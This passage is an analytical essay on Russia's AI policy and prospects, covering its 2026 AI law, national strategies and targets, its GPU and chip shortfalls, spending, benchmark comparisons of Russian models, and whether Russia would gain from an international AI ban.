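Most of the law took effect on 1 September 2026. The rules on sovereign and national models follow on 1 March 2027, according to Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026). From then, the government may name cases in which organisations must use only these models, beginning with state information systems. Systems running by that date have until 1 September 2032 to switch, provided they keep their data in Russia.

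Foreign models therefore remain legal, but the state can still limit their use. The lawyers Thotahewage and Tarasenko warn in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (2026) that the list of compulsory cases could grow beyond state systems, and that entering personal data into a foreign chatbot may break Russia's data laws. Vedomosti reported that in November 2026 Putin also proposed that smartphones show a window for choosing AI apps. This could steer people towards Russian products without blocking anything.

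### Does blocking access contradict Putin's claim?

A ban on using ChatGPT in Russia would not contradict what Putin said in 2023. He was talking about developing AI, and OpenAI would keep building models even if Russians could not use them.

His reason, that Russia must not fall behind, is harder to reconcile with such a ban, which would deprive the country's programmers and companies of the best available tools, as the businesses that opposed the March draft understood. A ban might also achieve little. When T-invariant described the draft, the main American chatbots were already unavailable from Russian internet addresses, and people reached them through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. Putin's statement in November 2026 that blocking technologies is "simply impossible" would directly contradict an access ban, but by then his government had given up the explicit power to impose one.

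### Selling the remedy abroad

Russia also hopes to sell its AI to other countries as an answer to Western dominance. Promoting Russian models abroad is one of the new law's aims. In June Alexander Vedyakhin, Sber's first deputy chief executive, said the bank was looking to Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania for countries that want their own AI but cannot afford to build it. He admitted that the first systems might be slower and less advanced than the best foreign ones, but offered lower prices and local adaptation. In *The rise of AI sovereignty* (2026), Gregory Asmolov treats the idea of AI sovereignty itself as a way for authoritarian governments to influence how the world governs AI.

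The offer could appeal to a government that shares Putin's dislike of American models, but it is less clear what that government would be buying. According to the Atlantic Council article, the law does not settle whether a buyer receives a copy of the model to run and change at home, or only access to a service in Russia. With a copy, the buyer would gain real independence but could also use the filters to silence its own opposition. If the buyer only had access to a service, a Russian company would control the updates and filters under Russian surveillance law, giving Moscow the kind of foreign control that worries Putin.

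## Can Russia lead in AI?

Putin reasons that if nobody can stop AI, Russia must be among the countries that lead it. He had described the stakes in grander terms on 1 September 2017, when he told students in Yaroslavl that "whoever becomes the leader in AI will rule the world". Nocetti (2020), writing for the French institute Ifri, called the remark hyperbole.

Taken literally, the remark implies that second place is nearly worthless. Russian officials have since used "leadership" more loosely, to mean either building the best models or using AI widely. Russia has a much better chance of leading in the use of AI than in building the best models.

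### From the 2019 strategy to the 2024 targets

Putin signed the first National AI Strategy in October 2019. It set the goal of "leading positions in the world" and gave reasons for optimism, including Russia's strong teaching of mathematics and physics and its pupils' victories in international olympiads. The strategy also warned that a few dominant companies were raising barriers against everyone else, and that Russia would fall behind without competitive AI.

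*Russia's AI Strategy* (2019), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, criticised the plan for having no concrete deadlines or budget and only vague measures of progress.

In 2023, Putin promised a revised strategy, bigger supercomputers, and more research on generative AI and large language models. The institutions he named included the Higher School of Economics and the technical universities MIPT and ITMO (www1.ru, 2023). *Russia-China Alliance Would Build Artificial Intelligence For Dictators* (Dubow, 2023) reports that Putin wanted top universities to offer more classes in applied AI and the state to spend more. He also called for an update to the national code of AI ethics.

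The revised strategy followed on 15 February 2024 in Decree No. 124, which added about 40 pages of amendments. TASS quoted unusually frank passages in which officials admitted that Russia lacked computing capacity, skilled people and innovative research, and that its own AI products were underdeveloped. They partly blamed "unfriendly" countries for restricting Russia's access to technology.

The new text also addressed CSET's complaint about vague measures. TASS and *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a report from the American think tank CSIS, give the main targets.

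| Measure | Starting point | Target for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 0.073 exaflops | 1 exaflop |
| Yearly sales of AI services | 12 billion rubles | 60 billion rubles |
| Yearly corporate investment in AI | 123 billion rubles | 850 billion rubles |
| AI graduates a year | 3,048 | 15,500 |
| Papers a year at top conferences | not given | 450 |
| Papers a year in top journals | not given | 450 |
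| Public trust in AI | 55% | 80% |

An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second. The computing target is almost 14 times the starting point, in line with Putin's promise of at least a tenfold increase.

The revision also added definitions of large generative models and strong AI, according to DataGuidance's *Russia*. Osadchuk (2025), whose organisation took part in the revision, writes that it provides for state support for large models and for creating the conditions for strong AI, an ideal Osadchuk considers still out of reach. CSIS nevertheless finds that the strategy names the United States and China as the leaders and focuses on applying AI, often with models developed abroad.

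On safety, the 2019 text already prohibited deliberately using AI to harm people, and called for developers to reduce risks and make their systems explainable. The 2024 revision introduced "trusted" AI, meaning technologies that meet security standards, do not discriminate, and cannot harm people, society or the state. No developer can guarantee this for a large language model. The main targets include a measure of how much the public trusts Russian systems but none of how safe they are, and trust can rise without safety improving.

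### A headquarters, nuclear power and a new date

By November 2025 Putin thought the state was moving too slowly. He told the AI Journey conference that existing working groups lacked the "administrative resource" to spread AI through the economy, and called for a national headquarters, or task force, with authority over every region and major sector. According to CSIS, he also tied regions' places in a yearly ranking to how fast they adopted AI.

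In February 2026 Putin created a presidential commission on AI. Its members include the defence minister, the director of the FSB security service and representatives of companies such as Yandex. It is responsible for Russian language models, electronic components, data centres and the electricity to run them. The commission is senior enough to settle disputes between ministries, but it can't get chips from suppliers that refuse to sell to Russia.

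The same problem limits Putin's plan to power AI with nuclear energy. NEI Magazine's *Putin links nuclear buildout to Russia's AI ambitions* reports him saying in 2025 that the growth of nuclear power would let Russia keep expanding its computing capacity. Russia is good at building reactors, and data centres need a great deal of electricity, so this is an advantage, but the extra power is of little use to AI developers without processors.

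On 26 November 2026 Putin proposed updating the strategy, with a new horizon of 2036, and adopting a national action plan, RT reported. His reasoning, according to *Путин предложил обновить стратегию РФ по ИИ, рассчитанную до 2036 года* (Balakirev, 2026), was that leading requires both advanced products and smooth cooperation between people and autonomous systems, and that Russia would have to reorganise its management, industry and social services accordingly.

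### The official case

Russia has large language models of its own, which few countries do. Sber says it trained its recent GigaChat models, Ultra and Lightning, from scratch for Russian-language tasks, according to *Europe's largest open-source release*, a press release reposted by Mid-East.info. A company that can do this has engineers who understand every stage of the work, and it can keep building models if foreign developers withdraw theirs.

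Officials also argue that using AI matters as much as inventing it. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko told a session at AI Journey that Putin wanted Russia to lead in applying AI widely as well as creating it, according to the Higher School of Economics. In February 2024, Prime Minister Mishustin said that AI had already brought the economy about 1 trillion rubles and would bring more than 10 trillion by 2030, adding almost 6% to GDP. TRT World's *Russian PM* (2024) also reports that he ranked Russia among the world's top three in digital technologies.

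That ranking is hard to believe for AI. When Alexander Vedyakhin of Sber spoke to Reuters, Russia ranked 31st of 83 countries, behind India and Brazil, on the Global AI Index compiled by the British company Tortoise Media. Vedyakhin did not dispute this position but was confident that Russia could improve it significantly by 2030 through its own generative models and supportive regulation.

The argument about use is stronger. A hospital doesn't need the world's best model to sort X-rays, and a country can gain a lot from technology that others invented. The clearest Russian example is military. CSIS concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat in Ukraine, and has kept developing it despite civilian casualties. Ukrainian specialists found no parts that would let an operator control the drone, but they did find enough onboard computing power for it to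 choose targets. Its makers built it without using one of the world's most capable AI models.

CSIS identified 705 components relevant to AI in Russian unmanned systems, and more than half came from American companies. Russia can evidently use AI effectively while still depending on the countries from which Putin wants independence.

### The critics' case

Dubow mainly argues that Putin's own policies caused the weaknesses he promised to repair. The invasion of Ukraine drove specialists abroad, strained the budget, brought sanctions on chips and cut researchers off from foreign colleagues. The Moscow Times' *Putin Wants Russia to Win the Artificial Intelligence Race* (2024) dates the isolation to 2014, when Russia's invasion of Crimea and the Donbas scared away international collaborators just as neural networks were taking off.

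The government's 2024 decree lists many of the same problems that Dubow does. The two disagree mainly about who is to blame and whether more state direction can help.

GZERO Media's *Putin takes aim at West's "AI monopoly"*, an American commentary on the 2023 speech, argues that state direction is part of the problem. Moscow distrusted Yandex, the country's most successful private technology company, and relied on state-owned firms such as Sber. GZERO Media thought that Putin would have to loosen control over industry to succeed, but that he was very unlikely to do so. Yandex has since gained a seat on the presidential commission, alongside the security services.

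Insecure ownership is a related worry. Gateway House, an Indian think tank, notes that a state-owned bank acquired half of Avito, Russia's largest classifieds site, in 2025. In *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, Kiselev (2026) argues that entrepreneurs without secure property rights or independent courts have little reason to build companies that powerful people might take. Arkady Volozh, the founder of Yandex, now runs Nebius from the Netherlands. In 2025, Nebius signed a multibillion-dollar contract to supply Microsoft with AI computing. Kiselev thinks no company based in Russia could have won that contract, given sanctions and clients' fears for their data.

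Kiselev goes too far in concluding that countries where a small circle holds power are bound to stagnate technologically. China is such a country, and Kiselev himself credits its DeepSeek models with changing the world economy. Rankings can also change quickly. GZERO Media cited a count of significant AI systems in which the United States had 16, Britain eight, China three and Russia one. Within a few years, Chinese companies were competing closely with American ones. But they had a huge home market, and far more money and much better access to chips than Russian companies have.

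### Chips, money and papers

In March 2025 Russian data centres held only about 10,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train and run AI, according to executives quoted in www1.ru's *AI Market in Russia Lacks Video Cards* (2025). They said the country needed 70,000 by 2030. A month earlier RFE/RL (2025), an American-funded broadcaster, reported an insider's estimate that Sber alone had acquired around 9,000 since February 2022. Both figures are uncertain, and if both were right, almost no GPUs would be left for anyone else in Russia. Even if the true total were several times higher, it would be far below the nearly 500,000 that Microsoft bought in 2024.

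The target of 1 exaflop is modest too. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about a million billion calculations per second at the low precision mostly used in AI training, so a thousand of them would reach 1 exaflop. Russia's 10,000 GPUs should already have passed that, which suggests that the target covers only the more precise calculations used in scientific computing, or only certain machines. At that higher precision, four supercomputers each exceeded 1 exaflop in July 2026, three of them American and one Chinese, according to a table from Moscow State University's nuclear physics institute (SINP MSU, 2026).

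China reported 2,185 exaflops of AI computing in June 2026 and plans 9,800 by 2030, according to *China plans to quadruple computing power for AI*. Russia hopes to have one exaflop in 2030. Comparing these figures exaggerates the gap if China's count low-precision calculations and Russia's counts high-precision ones, because an H100 chip can do up to about 30 times as many low-precision calculations. But dividing China's 2026 figure by 30 still leaves about 73 exaflops.

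Russia can't make up the difference with its own chips. Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* reports that Russian industry hopes to master 28-nanometre production, a 2011 technology, by 2030, while the leading AI developers use 3-nanometre chips. It puts Russia three to five years behind and says the Kremlin relies on smuggled hardware.

The Russian state allocated 5.2 billion rubles, or about $57 million at the time, to AI development for 2024, according to Interfax's *Russia to spend over 5 bln rubles to support development of AI*. Dubow calculates that the American government spent 50 times as much in 2022 and that venture capital firms invested seven times the government's amount, or some $20 billion. The Russian state figure understates Russia's effort because it leaves out spending by Sber and Yandex. But even the target of 850 billion rubles (about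 $11 billion) in yearly corporate investment by 2030 is roughly half of what American venture capital firms invested in 2022.

Russia has made more progress in AI research. *В 2024 году публикации по теме «Искусственный интеллект» превысили контрольные значения*, a release from Russia's science ministry, reports 165 papers in top journals in 2024, against a plan of 90, and 111 at top conferences. Reaching 450 of each by 2030 would be demanding but possible, requiring growth of about 18% a year in journal papers and 26% in conference papers. The ministry counted papers under a federal AI project, so the strategy's totals may include others.

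### How good are the models?

In June 2025 the newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that Sber's open GigaChat models scored far below Qwen 2.5 from China and Llama 3.1 from the United States. Sber's closed models scored much higher, with a coding result of 87% against 38% for the open one. Jack Clark, who writes the newsletter, found the jump suspicious, but he co-founded Anthropic, an American AI company, so he is not a neutral judge.

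Russian models also trailed on a set of mathematics problems in Russian, where one might expect them to do well. Wizwand's *Advanced Reasoning on ruMATH-500* lists the scores, which date from December 2025.

| Model | Developer's country | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 97.2% |
| o4-mini | United States | 95.8% |
| T-pro 2.0 | Russia | 94.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | 88.2% |
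| GPT-4o | United States | 76.6% |
| GigaChat 2 Max | Russia | 70.2% |
| YandexGPT 5 Pro | Russia | 68.2% |

DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini work through a problem at length before answering, which helps greatly in mathematics. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o are fairer comparisons for GigaChat and YandexGPT, and both still outperform them. The Russian model that did well, T-pro 2.0, comes from the bank T-Bank, whose engineers adapted it from China's Qwen3. It did far better than the flagship models Sber and Yandex developed themselves.

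Sber's models have improved since then. Sber's *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* reports that the company's newer model fixed 42.6% of the software faults in the SWE-bench Verified test, compared with 8.6% for the previous version and 44.8% for DeepSeek V3.2. The Russian model is smaller than DeepSeek's, with 430 billion parameters against 685 billion, and it did better on two Russian-language tests. On Terminal-Bench 2, which consists of longer tasks at a computer's command line, it scored 13.5%, compared with 29.2% for DeepSeek.

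These are Sber's own figures, and the choice of comparison model favors GigaChat. DeepSeek reported about 73% on SWE-bench Verified for V3.2 when the model reasons before answering, and it released a stronger model, V4 Pro, in April 2026. Epoch AI, an American research group that combines many tests into one score, rates Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max higher than V4 Pro. GigaChat is improving quickly, but the Chinese models it trails are improving too.

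CSIS finds that many Russian developers mostly adapt open models such as Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek for both government and military use, instead of building large ones from scratch. Dubow predicted in 2023 that Russia would import models and become China's junior partner. The prediction about imports has largely come true, although some of the imported models are American and French.

### What would Russia lose by abstaining?

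Putin's case against a ban assumes that Russia would lose a great deal if it alone stopped developing AI. That is plausible for a country close to the lead, but Russia's loss would depend much more on exactly what it gave up.

Russia would lose a lot by giving up AI altogether, both the productivity gains that Mishustin expects and, while its war lasts, a military advantage. But companies and officials could get most of those benefits from adapted foreign models. Russia would lose little at first if it banned only the training of models more powerful than today's best, because its companies cannot yet train them.

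Russia could lose more in the long term if it stopped training its own models. Chinese and American companies may stop releasing their best models openly, and Russia would then have fewer engineers able to build replacements. It would also give up the chance to catch up if someone found a much cheaper way to train powerful models. These are good reasons to keep some capacity at home, but they don't justify the much higher cost of racing for first place.

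Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. If that is true, and Russia is years behind with a small fraction of its rivals' chips, then continuing to develop AI will not save it from being ruled. Its best hope would be that nobody takes the lead, which only an agreed ban or some other shared limit could ensure. On Putin's premise, Russia has more to gain from such an agreement than the United States or China, which can each still hope to win.
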